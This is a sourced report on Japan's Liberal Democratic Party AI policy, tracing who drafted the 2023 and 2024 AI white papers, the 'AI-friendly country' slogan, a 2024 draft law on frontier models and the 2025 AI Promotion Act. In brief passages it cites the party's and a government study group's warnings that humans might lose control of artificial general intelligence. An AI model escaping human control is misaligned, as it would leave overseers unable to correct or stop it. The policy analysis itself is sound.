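# Takuya Hirai, Akihisa Shiozaki and the Liberal Democratic Party's AI policy

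## Who did what on the 2023 and 2024 white papers

Takuya Hirai and Akihisa Shiozaki are politicians in the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, and both have worked on its artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Hirai became Japan's first digital minister in 2021 and leads the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society. Shiozaki, a lawyer by training, entered the House of Representatives in 2021. In 2023 he was secretary-general of the headquarters' Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, which wrote the LDP's first white paper on AI. The team published a second in April 2024. Both papers are party proposals to the government, not official government reports as white papers often are, and have no legal force.

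Hirai heads the headquarters and Shiozaki ran a team inside it, but the documents only partly support crediting them jointly with both papers. A third politician, Masaaki Taira, chaired the team for both papers, outside lawyers helped write the first, and Shiozaki had left his post before the second appeared.

### From project team to prime minister

The LDP develops its policies in the Policy Research Council, a large internal body whose divisions roughly match the government's ministries. The headquarters, which is part of that council, has published a yearly programme called *Digital Nippon* since 2010. The LDP's *Digital Nippon 2023* (2023) traces the government's Digital Agency, which opened in September 2021, back to the 2020 edition.

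For the 2023 edition, the headquarters for the first time divided part of its work among five project teams, which covered disaster response, AI, web3 (internet services built on blockchains), digital skills and digital security. Each team heard from experts and drafted its own paper. The headquarters then summarised the five papers in *Digital Nippon* and attached them as annexes. The headquarters' officers include the heads of fourteen council divisions, among them justice, education and defence, so the members who handle those subjects for the party have at least had a chance to see any paper that passes through it.

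A team's paper then needs approval from the Policy Research Council to become party policy. Taira announced the approval on social media in 2023, writing that both the AI paper and the web3 paper "are now LDP policies". The post survives in English on a page by nishio (2023), *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*, along with a machine translation of the party's notice that the papers had gone to the prime minister.

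The last step is a handover to the government. The prime minister received the 2023 AI paper, but *Digital Nippon* usually goes to the digital minister. In 2025 Taira, by then digital minister, received the proposals of a headquarters in which he had been a senior officer, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). His successor, Matsumoto, received the next edition on 21 May 2026, according to the agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026"* (2026).

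The party has also kept its internal stages. When it prepared an AI spending proposal in April 2026, the proposal went next to a meeting of the headquarters the following day, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*. But an AI and web3 subcommittee under the headquarters has replaced the project team as the drafting body, and it issued the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Taira chairs that subcommittee too, according to the programme for a 2026 conference talk, *AI & Blockchain*.

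The officer lists at the back of the LDP's *Digital Nippon 2023* and *Digital Nippon 2024* are the best evidence of who held which post. The 2023 lists are dated January and February 2023, and the 2024 lists appeared in May 2024.

| Politician | Headquarters, early 2023 | AI project team, early 2023 | Headquarters, May 2024 | AI project team, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takuya Hirai | Head | No post | Head | No post |
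| Masaaki Taira | Acting head (one of three) | Chair | Acting head (one of two) | Chair |
| Akihisa Shiozaki | Deputy secretary-general (one of twelve) | Secretary-general | No post | No post |
| Takuo Komori | Deputy secretary-general (one of twelve) | No post | No post | Secretary-general |

As secretary-general of the project team, Shiozaki ran its work under its chair. He held the post as a first-term legislator. It is separate from the post of secretary-general of the whole LDP, whose holder is one of the most powerful people in Japanese politics.

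### The 2023 paper

The AI team's list of officers is dated 25 January 2023, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team began work in February, and by 30 March it had a full draft of the LDP's *AI White Paper* (2023). The cover was marked "strictly confidential", but on the same day the law firm Atsumi & Sakai announced the draft's publication and linked to the full text.

The paper drew on seven hearings, the last held about a week before the date on the draft. The LDP's *AI White Paper (Summary)* (2023) names three of the experts: Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, Kazuto Ataka of Keio University and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. Matsuo warned that large language models would probably affect almost all existing white-collar work. By August 2024 he was chairing both of the government's expert panels on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes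 of a joint meeting of the AI Strategy Council and the AI study group (2024).

The paper names Taira as chair and credits a working group of four named lawyers with helping to organise and write it. One of them was Hiroyuki Sanbe, a partner at Atsumi & Sakai. Two others, Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura, were advising the government on AI a little over a year later as members of panels under Matsuo, Okada on the strategy council and Tonomura on the group studying possible AI legislation.

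Help of this kind seems to be normal in the headquarters. In its 2024 paper, which the party published together with *Digital Nippon 2024*, the web3 team thanks a working group of mainly outside lawyers for a great deal of help in sorting out the issues and writing the paper. It would be a mistake to read either paper as the work of only the politicians on the cover.

Two organisations go further and name a particular person as an author. In *AI White Paper* (2023), its notice of the draft, Atsumi & Sakai lists Sanbe under "Authors" and the project team as publisher. The firm adds that the white paper includes recommendations from Sanbe's working group. The McCain Institute, an American policy institute that hosted Shiozaki as a speaker, describes him in its biography, *Akihisa Shiozaki*, as "the lead author of the LDP's landmark AI White Paper (2023)".

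Neither source is disinterested. A law firm has reason to advertise a partner's part in national policy, and speakers often supply their own conference biographies. The McCain Institute biography was also written some time after the events, since it mentions a 2025 law. Still, its claim that Shiozaki was "lead author" fits the role of a project team's secretary-general, and nothing in the paper contradicts it. Shiozaki probably directed the drafting, while the lawyers wrote much of the text and Taira was responsible for the result. But that biography is the only source for "lead author", so the description should be attributed to it.

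The summary of the final version has the date 13 April 2023 in its file name, and the title no longer has the draft label. On 9 May the two project teams submitted the paper, together with the web3 paper, to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his official residence, according to an LDP notice dated 11 May, which nishio translated. Besides Kishida, the notice names only Taira, as chair of both teams, and Hirai, as head of the headquarters above them. It does not mention Shiozaki, who was secretary-general of both teams. It also does not list who was in the room, so it is unclear from the notice whether Hirai or Shiozaki attended.

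### The 2024 paper

The team's second paper, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024: New Strategies in Stage II*, is dated 11 April 2024 and introduced the aim of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. The team held 34 sessions for it from April 2023 to April 2024, compared with seven hearings for the first paper.

Shiozaki must have been secretary-general for fewer than half of those months. In September 2023 he became parliamentary vice-minister of health, a junior government post, and his entry in the health ministry's *Profiles of Committee Members* lists the AI project team among his past posts. By then he was leading a ministry project on healthcare start-ups that had a task force on digital medicine and AI, so he was still working on the subject.

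Komori took over as secretary-general. *Digital Nippon 2024* does not give the date of the change, but it lists Komori in the post in May 2024 and does not list Shiozaki as an officer anywhere. Komori was the only newcomer among the team's eleven officers in 2024. The other ten had also served in 2023, so the team still had plenty of people besides Shiozaki who knew the first paper.

No document shows that Shiozaki contributed to the 2024 white paper. The McCain Institute's biography doesn't credit him with any part in it, even though it credits him with a "central role" in both the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 effort on rules for AI developers, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025. He may well have talked to former colleagues while he was at the ministry. He certainly had an indirect influence, since the 2024 paper opens with the 2023 paper and describes it as the "Big Bang" of Japanese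 AI.

The working group of lawyers is easier to trace into 2024. In February, two months before the second paper, the group's members proposed a draft law on the most powerful AI models.

### Who promoted the papers

Shiozaki advocated publicly for the first paper. In July 2023 Nikkei (2023) listed him, under his project-team title, as a speaker at its symposium on generative AI, alongside the head of Google Cloud in Japan and the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa. The symposium was the first in a series, and more than 3,000 people followed it. On 25 July he spoke at WebX, an international technology conference in Tokyo, in a twenty-minute session with Marc Mathieu of the American software company Salesforce on how countries can keep up with new technologies. According to WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki* (2023), the organisers introduced him as secretary-general of the AI and web3 teams. He holds degrees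 from Stanford and the Wharton School, and much of his legal practice was international, which helps explain his fluency with foreign audiences.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, held a session with the team on 10 April 2023, eleven days after the date on the draft and three days before the date on the final summary. The hearings were over and the text was complete, so Altman had little room to change the paper, and the session probably did more to raise its profile.

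Taira promoted the white papers by announcing the council's approval himself and posting the 2023 draft and summary, as well as *Digital Nippon 2024*, on his own website. In August 2024 he had two sessions at the next WebX conference, according to WebX's *Masaaki Taira* (2024), though the listing does not connect either with the white paper.

The best evidence that the second paper was promoted is that the communications ministry circulated the Japanese text to officials and their advisers as reference material at one of its meetings. The headquarters also included a summary in *Digital Nippon 2024* six weeks after the paper came out. There is no record of Hirai or Komori making a run of appearances comparable to Shiozaki's in July 2023.

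### Hirai's part, and the word "co-architects"

Hirai's contribution was sponsorship, not work on the text. He led the body that created the AI team, gave it standing in the party and carried its papers into the yearly programme. Such backing is valuable in a party where many groups compete to make policy, and having a former digital minister in charge must have helped.

The headquarters' own meetings suggest that the AI team did most of the AI work. *Digital Nippon 2023* lists eleven sessions that the headquarters held between February and April 2023, mostly on government cloud services, local authorities' computer systems and data. One had AI in its title, a presentation by Amazon Web Services on 27 April, after the white paper was finished. In the spring of 2024 the headquarters held twelve more sessions, mainly on data and the protection of personal information, and none had AI in its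 title. Hirai was not an officer of the AI team in either year.

Hirai signed the foreword to *Digital Nippon 2024*, a volume that summarises the AI paper. The foreword is a one-page essay on a Japanese "digital way" and mentions generative AI only once, in a sentence that also mentions web3. It is weak evidence that he helped to write the AI paper.

In February 2023 Hirai headed the headquarters and Shiozaki was one of its twelve deputy secretaries-general. The AI team reported to the headquarters. No document shows the two men drafting, chairing a session or presenting either paper together. After his time at the health ministry, Shiozaki returned to the headquarters to work on a different subject. In early 2025 Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that he was leading the headquarters' new working group on web3.

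The documents do show a working partnership between Shiozaki and Taira. In October 2022, Shiozaki was already secretary-general of the web3 team and Taira its chair, three months before they took the same posts on the AI team, and they used outside lawyers on both teams. This may partly explain how a new team could produce a national strategy in about two months.

The LDP does much of its policy work behind closed doors. In a set of slides, the LDP's *Proposal on the Organisation and Running of the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society*, a group of young outside advisers whom the party calls "reverse mentors" complained that it keeps speakers and their remarks private at policy meetings, to encourage lively debate, and releases hardly any of the material. They wanted different levels of secrecy instead of a blanket rule. The first part of their full report, Iida, Ujiie and colleagues'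 *Collected Proposals on the LDP's Digital Policy*, also covers how the headquarters is organised and run. Under such rules, Hirai could have debated the 2023 draft with Shiozaki at length without any public record of it.

Based on public information, Taira and Shiozaki can fairly be called "co-architects" of the 2023 white paper, as long as the lawyers are also credited. Hirai sponsored both papers. Credit for the 2024 paper goes first to Taira, as chair, and Komori, who was listed as secretary-general that spring.

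## What the white papers meant by an AI-friendly country

Many of the policies behind the 2024 aim of an "AI-friendly" country come from the 2023 white paper, in which the project team argued above all for moving quickly.

### The case in 2023

The team objected to the government's plans for its national AI strategy. The government had issued the strategy in 2019, with the aim of an "AI-ready society", and had updated it every year up to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a progress report in one chapter of a broader innovation strategy. In the LDP's 2023 draft, the team called for a full new strategy and a central body, with more staff, to run AI policy.

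Japan was starting from a weak position. Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of the previous year's submissions to CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, while Chinese authors accounted for 45% and American authors for 21%. About 21% of Japanese companies had introduced AI, compared with 44% in the United States. The Swiss business school IMD had ranked Japan 29th of 63 countries for digital competitiveness and last for its use of data.

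The experts the team consulted agreed that Japan would struggle, at least in the short term, to build a competitive foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) with domestic resources alone. The team therefore recommended starting with foreign models. Japanese companies would build products on them or form partnerships with their developers, gain knowledge from the work and perhaps sell the results abroad. Meanwhile, the government would keep funding basic research so that Japan could develop its own models. Doing both made sense because a company that builds on someone else's model learns much more about using models than about training them.

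The team cited research showing that AI models improve dramatically once their training reaches 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations. Few organisations anywhere could supply that much computing power, and one training run could last months. The team wanted the government to expand computing facilities that companies and researchers could share, like the AI cloud service that a national research institute already ran.

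The team worried that a lack of Japanese data would make AI work less well for Japan than for other countries. People using foreign image generators, for example, had trouble getting the pictures of Japan they wanted because the models had been trained on too little Japanese material. The team proposed supplying good Japanese data to developers in Japan and abroad, which suited a country that expected to depend on foreign models for a while.

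The government would also be an early user of AI. The team suggested using it to draft ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, write minutes and check application forms for mistakes, and wanted several pilot projects to start immediately. It hoped local authorities and companies would take more risks with AI if the national government went first.

Since 2019 Japan had relied mainly on voluntary guidelines, but the team asked the government to look at where new laws might be necessary, starting with serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy. The team warned that if Japan deliberately chose a framework completely different from those of Europe and the US, the risks would eventually outweigh the benefits. It argued that AI products increasingly crossed borders, the leading foundation models came mostly from Western platforms, and security risks were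 growing. A wide gap between Japanese and foreign rules would probably isolate Japan's AI market.

This argument works best if Europe and the US have similar rules. In 2023 the team thought the two were cooperating on compatible laws. A year later, in its second paper, the team described the EU as moving towards a comprehensive law and the US as relying on company commitments and existing legislation. Japan could hardly match both. By June 2025 a member of the government's AI Strategy Council was describing a backlash against overregulation in Europe and confusion in the US, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the council's fourteenth meeting (2025). Isolation was still a danger, but it was no longer a clear argument for any particular kind of law.

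### The 2024 definition

The phrase "AI-friendly" first appears in the white papers in the subtitle of the April 2024 edition, "Toward the World's Most AI-Friendly Country". Neither the Japanese draft of March 2023 nor that paper's English translation uses it. The team presented the 2024 edition as a strategy for "Stage II", its name for a period in which more people would build and use AI and nobody could predict what the next year would bring.

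The LDP defined the aim as making Japan the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to research, develop and implement. The Japanese phrase for "understands" can also mean "is sympathetic to", so the definition probably covers goodwill towards AI as well as knowledge of it. The team added that Japan should minimise the risks to its people and maximise the benefits. The English translation uses "profits", but the Japanese word can mean either, and "benefits" fits much better.

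The strategy has two halves, competitiveness and safety, and the team argued that they support each other. People who feel safe will use AI more and do more research on it, and that research will produce better safety technology. On competitiveness, the team argued that wider use of AI generates data and shows developers what customers need, which leads to better products and more use.

In its recommendations on competitiveness, the team asked the government to help secure data centres, and tied this directly to the slogan. It cited a forecast that Japanese demand for servers and storage would grow by 15.8% a year until 2030, compared with 12.9% worldwide, and reach about ¥1 trillion in 2030. The team wanted much of this capacity in Japan, to protect important data, give nearby users faster service and keep systems running in an emergency. The government would encourage private companies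 to invest by offering financial and other support, though the team did not say how much. The team recognised that electricity could be an obstacle, and in a separate recommendation it asked the government to find ways to supply enough power quickly and cheaply, preferably from low-carbon sources.

The team wanted to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up after the team made an emergency proposal in December 2023. It was the third such institute in the world, after those of the UK and the US. The team wanted it to study ways of testing AI systems, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The institute would also recruit specialists, consider how outside certification might work and produce training materials for people such as chief AI officers, who lead an organisation's use of AI. The government would have to provide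 the money and staff, but the team again gave no figures.

The training materials are an example of how the two halves fit together. In the competitiveness half, the team had recommended that more organisations appoint chief AI officers to lead adoption, and now the safety institute would help to train them. The team had also found that organisations held back from AI partly because they worried about its risks and about breaking the rules. Clear guidance and reliable tests probably do lead such organisations to use AI more.

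The argument is less convincing for a company racing to release a powerful model, because testing takes time and a bad result may delay the launch. The team wrote about a "balance" between rules and innovation, which suggests it knew the two could conflict, but it gave no example of a conflict and did not say which should take priority. It called for a minimum of binding law for the models with the greatest risks.

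The 2024 paper also contains a short warning about loss of control, which the 2023 draft does not mention. The team wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) might one day arrive, that humans might become unable to control it, and that experts around the world were already warning of disaster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has often given this warning, had spoken to the team five weeks earlier.

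The warning about loss of control is one sentence at the end of a list of risks that ranges from inaccurate answers to AI addiction. The team immediately added that worries about risk must not make people hesitate to use or develop AI. It made no recommendation specifically about loss of control, although the institute's tests and the proposed law could both be relevant to it.

The phrase "AI-friendly" comes from the team's collective paper, which appeared after Shiozaki had left. Neither he nor Hirai seems to have used it in a dated public statement of his own, so there is no good reason to call it either man's slogan.

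### The slogan in government

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba used similar language less than a year after the second paper. In *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA for the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, Ishiba (2025) told the countries supporting the G7's work on AI rules that Japan would use a planned AI law to become the "friendliest country in the world" for researching, developing and deploying AI. The quotation comes from the official English translation, so "friendliest" may be the translator's choice.

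Ishiba's remarks in Japanese at the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025, five days after the AI Promotion Act passed, are better recorded. The Cabinet Office quotes him as aiming for the country where it is easiest to research, develop and implement AI, which matches the second half of the party's definition almost word for word. Yasushi Hosaka, a deputy to Masaaki Taira at the Digital Agency, used the party's exact slogan in a written statement for the same meeting. Neither man mentioned the white paper, but the phrase almost certainly came from the party, because the wording is so close and the project team's former chair was in the cabinet. A third politician at the meeting, Hideto Kawasaki of the communications ministry, described a slightly different version of the phrase as the aim of the Act.

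The Act requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI, and the cabinet approved the first one on 23 December 2025. In the English version of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the title of the opening chapter includes the aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government's Japanese draft put this more plainly as "the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI", and ministers adopted the draft without changes, according to the minutes of their meeting on 19 December. Jiji Press, in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), translated the aim as offering "the best environment" for AI.

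| Date | Speaker or document | Wording of the aim | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | LDP, second white paper | World's most AI-friendly country | Japanese |
| March 2025 | Ishiba, video message | Friendliest country for AI research, development and deployment | English translation |
| June 2025 | Hosaka, in the Cabinet Office minutes | World's most AI-friendly country | Japanese |
| June 2025 | Ishiba, in the same minutes | Country where it is easiest to research, develop and implement AI | Japanese |
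| December 2025 | Draft Basic Plan, adopted unchanged | Country where it is easiest to develop and use AI | Japanese |
| December 2025 | Cabinet Office, Basic Plan | Most AI-friendly country in the world | English translation |

In Japanese, Ishiba and the plan's drafters mostly kept the practical half of the party's definition, about making AI easy to build and use, and left out the half about understanding it. Readers of the English versions could easily miss this and think that the government had adopted the whole slogan. The plan does address understanding elsewhere. It attributes slow adoption partly to people not knowing enough about AI's effects and risks, and encourages every generation to "try it out first".

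The government also kept the argument about safety, under the name "Trustworthy AI". It reasoned that the risks of AI make people anxious, that anxious people won't try it, and that without users Japan won't develop much AI of its own. It also hoped to turn Japan's reputation for reliability into a commercial advantage. In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, written for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Tanabe (2026) compared the idea with the OECD's AI principles and found a strong emphasis on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. Tanabe added that the US and the EU have different priorities and methods. The government said less about loss of control than the party had. The plan's opening chapter lists risks including discrimination, disinformation and cyberattacks, but not AI that people can no longer control.

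### From "AI-friendly" to "AI-driven"

In May 2026 the party replaced the aim with a bigger one. It released *AI White Paper 2.0* as part of the *Digital Nippon 2026* package, as MLex reported in *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*. *AI White Paper 2.0*, written by the subcommittee that had succeeded the project team, says the party issued its first white paper in spring 2023 and has since pursued a strategy under the banner of "the world's most AI-friendly society".

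That dates the slogan about a year too early. It also changes "country" to "society", but the same change appears in the Japanese text, so it was not the translator's. The sentence is defensible as a loose description of three years of policy, since the 2023 paper contained many of the ideas that the slogan later covered, but it is not reliable evidence of when the slogan began.

The subcommittee also wrote that the party's white papers had "reliably" become government policy, and gave the AI Strategy Council and the Hiroshima AI Process as examples. The project team had made much the same claim in 2024. The claim has some support, because the 2023 paper asked for a central body and for an active role in making international rules, including at that year's G7 summit. But the LDP's list of the team's sessions shows that Cabinet Office officials briefed the team on the new council on 11 May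 2023, only two days after the prime minister received the paper. The government must have been planning the council before then. It may have been responding to the draft, public since March, or may have reached the same conclusion independently.

The new aim is an "AI-driven nation", in which the government and companies would redesign their work on the assumption that AI is always available. The party calls this "AI transformation", or AX. It goes further than an AI-friendly country, which makes it easy for people to build and use AI. The subcommittee went further because of the arrival of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without instructions at every step. It expected the change to be painful as well as useful, and asked for retraining and stronger safety nets for people who lose their jobs.

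It also called for "AI sovereignty", meaning that no other country should control the chips, computing power, data and electricity on which Japanese AI depends. Japan would secure its own capacity in areas such as defence and public administration, use the best foreign technology elsewhere, and make itself hard to replace as a supplier. Japan already has some leverage because its companies hold 78% of the world market for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used to make chips.

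The biggest change since 2023 is in the party's ambitions for domestic models. The first paper reported a consensus that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model alone. In 2026 the party asked the economy ministry to develop one for robots and other machines, under a project with a budget of ¥387.3 billion for that fiscal year. By 2027 the project is meant to produce a basis for AI agents that matches the world's top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of overall AI performance. That would be a very large advance in four years, and the party offered little evidence that Japan could achieve it.

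The government was using much of this vocabulary within two months. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, promotes AX and an open "AI Sovereignty", and puts the same emphasis on making Japan indispensable to other countries. The older slogan no longer appears in the opening chapter's title, but the text still commits Japan to becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

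The 2023 idea of the government as an early customer has made the most visible progress, and 180,000 government employees now use AI in their work. Results in the wider economy are worse, and the government acknowledged in the second plan that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both AI use and private investment.

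## The plan for binding rules on the most powerful models

In early 2024 Japan relied on voluntary guidelines and codes of conduct ("soft law") for AI, alongside general laws on matters such as privacy and product safety. That February, advisers to the LDP's project team proposed duties the state could enforce ("hard law") for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The government instead chose a law without penalties, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but by November 2026 it was preparing to add penalties.

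### The draft law of February 2024

On 16 February 2024 the project team received an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Five members of the team's working group wrote it as their own proposal, not as party policy. They were the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Jun Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University.

In their slides for the LDP, the five argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to binding law while Japan stayed with guidelines. The American example was weak even then, because President Biden's 2023 order on AI bound only federal agencies and the reporting rule for cloud computing companies was still a proposal.

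Their better argument was about information, and they made it with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the G7's Hiroshima AI Process launches a service in Japan. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk. In the other, an American company voluntarily gives Japan some information in normal times. When something goes wrong, the company deals first with the American and European regulators that have legal powers over it, so Japan gets less information and gets it later.

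The law would work in stages. First, the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The plan left open how to measure scale, whether companies would have to notify the government themselves, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan. The law was not aimed at small models or start-ups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024).

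Each designated developer would then have seven duties:

1. Test its AI for safety in especially risky areas, using both its own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with the government and other companies.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
4. Have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them.
5. Adopt ways of telling users when generative AI is in use.
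6. Publish what its AI can and cannot do.
7. Promote research on the risks of AI to society.

These duties came from the voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the US government. They covered all but the eighth, a promise to develop AI for society's greatest challenges. Basing the duties on these commitments was shrewd, because a company could hardly call a duty unreasonable after promising to do the same thing.

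The law would state the duties only in general terms. Companies or industry associations would write the detailed standards, such as how often to test a model, because they could keep up with the technology better than legislators. This is called co-regulation, and Japan already used it for large digital platforms.

Developers would report regularly on their compliance, either to the government or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute. The government would review the reports, publish its findings and, in some cases, require corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand more information and inspect its premises. A developer that failed to report or disobeyed an order could face fines or criminal penalties, but the plan left the amounts to be decided later.

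### From the white paper to the study group

The project team took up the idea two months later in its April 2024 white paper, which recommended minimal legal duties for models with extremely high risks and soft law for most other AI. In May the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended rules for large foundation models, so the party and the government seemed to agree.

The government's tone soon changed. In early August Prime Minister Kishida promised that any new law would be friendly to innovation and business and could adapt to changes in the technology, according to Japan Up Close (2024). His promise was compatible with the draft law but had a different emphasis.

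The government gave the question to a study group under Yutaka Matsuo, who had advised the project team on its first white paper. Ikegai and Tonomura, two of the five people who wrote the draft law, were members of the group, which decided against their approach. The group heard from fifteen witnesses, including Google, Microsoft and Meta on a single day in September.

In the draft interim report that the Cabinet Office published on 26 December 2024, the group recommended regulating by law only where companies could not be expected to deal with a problem voluntarily. It accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but thought Japanese companies take the law so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back unnecessarily from research and new services.

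The group also thought existing law covered most of the risks from AI. It listed fourteen kinds of risk, from leaked trade secrets to deepfakes, and named relevant laws for twelve. The other two were people being harmed through their relationship with a chatbot and humans losing control of artificial general intelligence. The group did not propose to fill the gap on loss of control, although that risk mainly concerns the most advanced models, which the draft law was meant to cover.

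It also questioned whether size was a good guide to danger. The EU placed extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the US required reports above 10²⁶, but developers were now building powerful models that did not depend on scale. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold but a weaker one to the draft law, which had not yet set a threshold.

The group did want a law for one purpose, which was to give the government a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, to cooperate with its investigations of AI. The government could not investigate without their help.

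### The AI Promotion Act

The group submitted the final version of its interim report on 4 February 2025, and the government sent a bill to parliament on 28 February, according to *Reading the New AI Law* by Fukuoka (2025), a lawyer who had been a member of the group. The upper house passed the bill on 28 May, and most of the Act took effect on 4 June. One version of the Cabinet Office's summary sheet misprints the year of both these dates as the sixth year of the Reiwa era (2024), but another copy has the correct year, 2025.

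The Act has 28 articles, most of them about what the government should do. It creates an AI headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet, to draft the basic plan. In its article-by-article explanation, the Cabinet Office grouped the bill with laws that set out principles for a field, and said it had modeled the bill on a health and medical strategy law.

Three articles matter most for companies. Under Article 7, any business that develops, provides or uses AI "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), contains no penalty for ignoring any of these articles.

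| | Draft law, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of certain foundation models, designated by the government | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Main duties | Seven safety measures | Cooperate with government measures; try to make active use of AI |
| Regular safety reports | Required | Not required |
| Investigation | Demands for information, inspections of premises | Research into cases of harm, requests for cooperation |
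| Government's response | Required corrections, published reviews | Guidance, advice and information |
| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |

The Act covers far more businesses than the draft law would have but requires much less of them. It still has some force. *Japan's AI Legislation* (Saito, Nanba and Sano, 2026), written for the law firm One Asia Lawyers, cites press reports that the government might publicly name companies in some cases, which a company with customers in Japan would want to avoid.

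Parliament also left room for a stricter law. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any measures it finds necessary. Committees in both houses added non-binding resolutions asking the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers appeared that existing law could not handle. The committees also asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid overburdening companies.

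The LDP has since described the 2024 draft as the foundation of the Act. The draft did help to start a debate about legislation, and some of the same people stayed involved. But the description is misleading about the content, because the Act contains neither the draft's designation of frontier developers nor any of its seven duties.

### Why the plan changed

The fullest explanation comes from Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington. CSIS originally published his analysis in February 2025 as *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. Habuka writes that AI risks are complex and that nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models very well. He adds that President Trump had repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, and that Europeans were worrying that their own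 rules had gone too far. He also notes that the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made any ambitious law hard to pass.

Some of these reasons fit the dates better than others. The study group published its draft almost four weeks before Trump took office, so the repeal cannot explain the draft, although Trump had already won the election after promising the repeal. The LDP lost its majority while the group was working, which probably mattered more. Kishida made his remarks in August, before both elections, so the government was already leaning towards a lighter law.

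The group had already rejected rules aimed only at large models when DeepSeek, a cheap and powerful Chinese model, caused a stir in Japan in January 2025. Habuka therefore rules out DeepSeek as the reason for the decision.

### The arguments for and against the lighter law

The best argument for the lighter law is that Japan was far behind in using AI. In its summary of the bill, the Cabinet Office reported that 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56% in China and 46% in the United States. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. If Japanese companies do overreact to new rules, even a modest law could widen the gap. The lighter law also let the government learn more about AI before deciding what to regulate, whereas rules based on model size would have looked dated within a year.

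However, the argument about cautious Japanese companies hardly applies to the 2024 draft, which would have mainly affected the developers of the most powerful models, nearly all of them foreign. The study group noted that foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan and that getting them to comply could be difficult. A duty to cooperate that carries no penalty is likely to work best on the domestic companies that least needed it. The Act also does not solve the problem in the second scenario, in which a developer complies first with the governments that can punish it.

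Public opinion figures cited by the government also count against the lighter law. In the same summary of the bill, the government reported that 77% of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules were enough for AI to be used safely. The figures come from a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, published in 2023.

| Country | AI needs regulation | Existing rules are enough to use AI safely |
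|---|---|---|
| Japan | 77% | 13% |
| United States | 67% | 30% |
| Germany | 65% | 39% |
| China | 56% | 74% |

Japan ranked around the middle of the 17 countries in demand for regulation, as the study group acknowledged, but the choice of countries makes its demand look exceptional. The 13% is more striking because it was the lowest figure of any country surveyed. Neither question asked whether people wanted penalties or a special law for frontier models, so the survey is better evidence of distrust in the existing rules than of support for the draft.

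Later polls are similar but ask different questions. In a survey from March and April 2024 that the Cabinet Office cited when explaining the bill, about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hopeful than anxious about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxious. The government took this as evidence that anxiety keeps people from using AI, though hopeful people are also more likely to try it. In another survey, which the study group cited, 66% of 4,000 people wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the criminal use and misuse of AI.

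The lighter law was a reasonable way to encourage ordinary businesses to use AI, but a poor substitute for rules on frontier developers. The government could have adopted both, since the 2024 draft would not have regulated ordinary businesses.

### Hirai's and Shiozaki's parts

Shiozaki's McCain Institute biography credits him with a "central role" in the Act but does not describe what he did. He had left the project team before the lawyers submitted their draft, and he was neither a member of the study group nor one of its witnesses. He may have worked on the bill inside the party in early 2025, when he was again active in the headquarters. But without a document from the time, the claim of a central role should be attributed to the biography.

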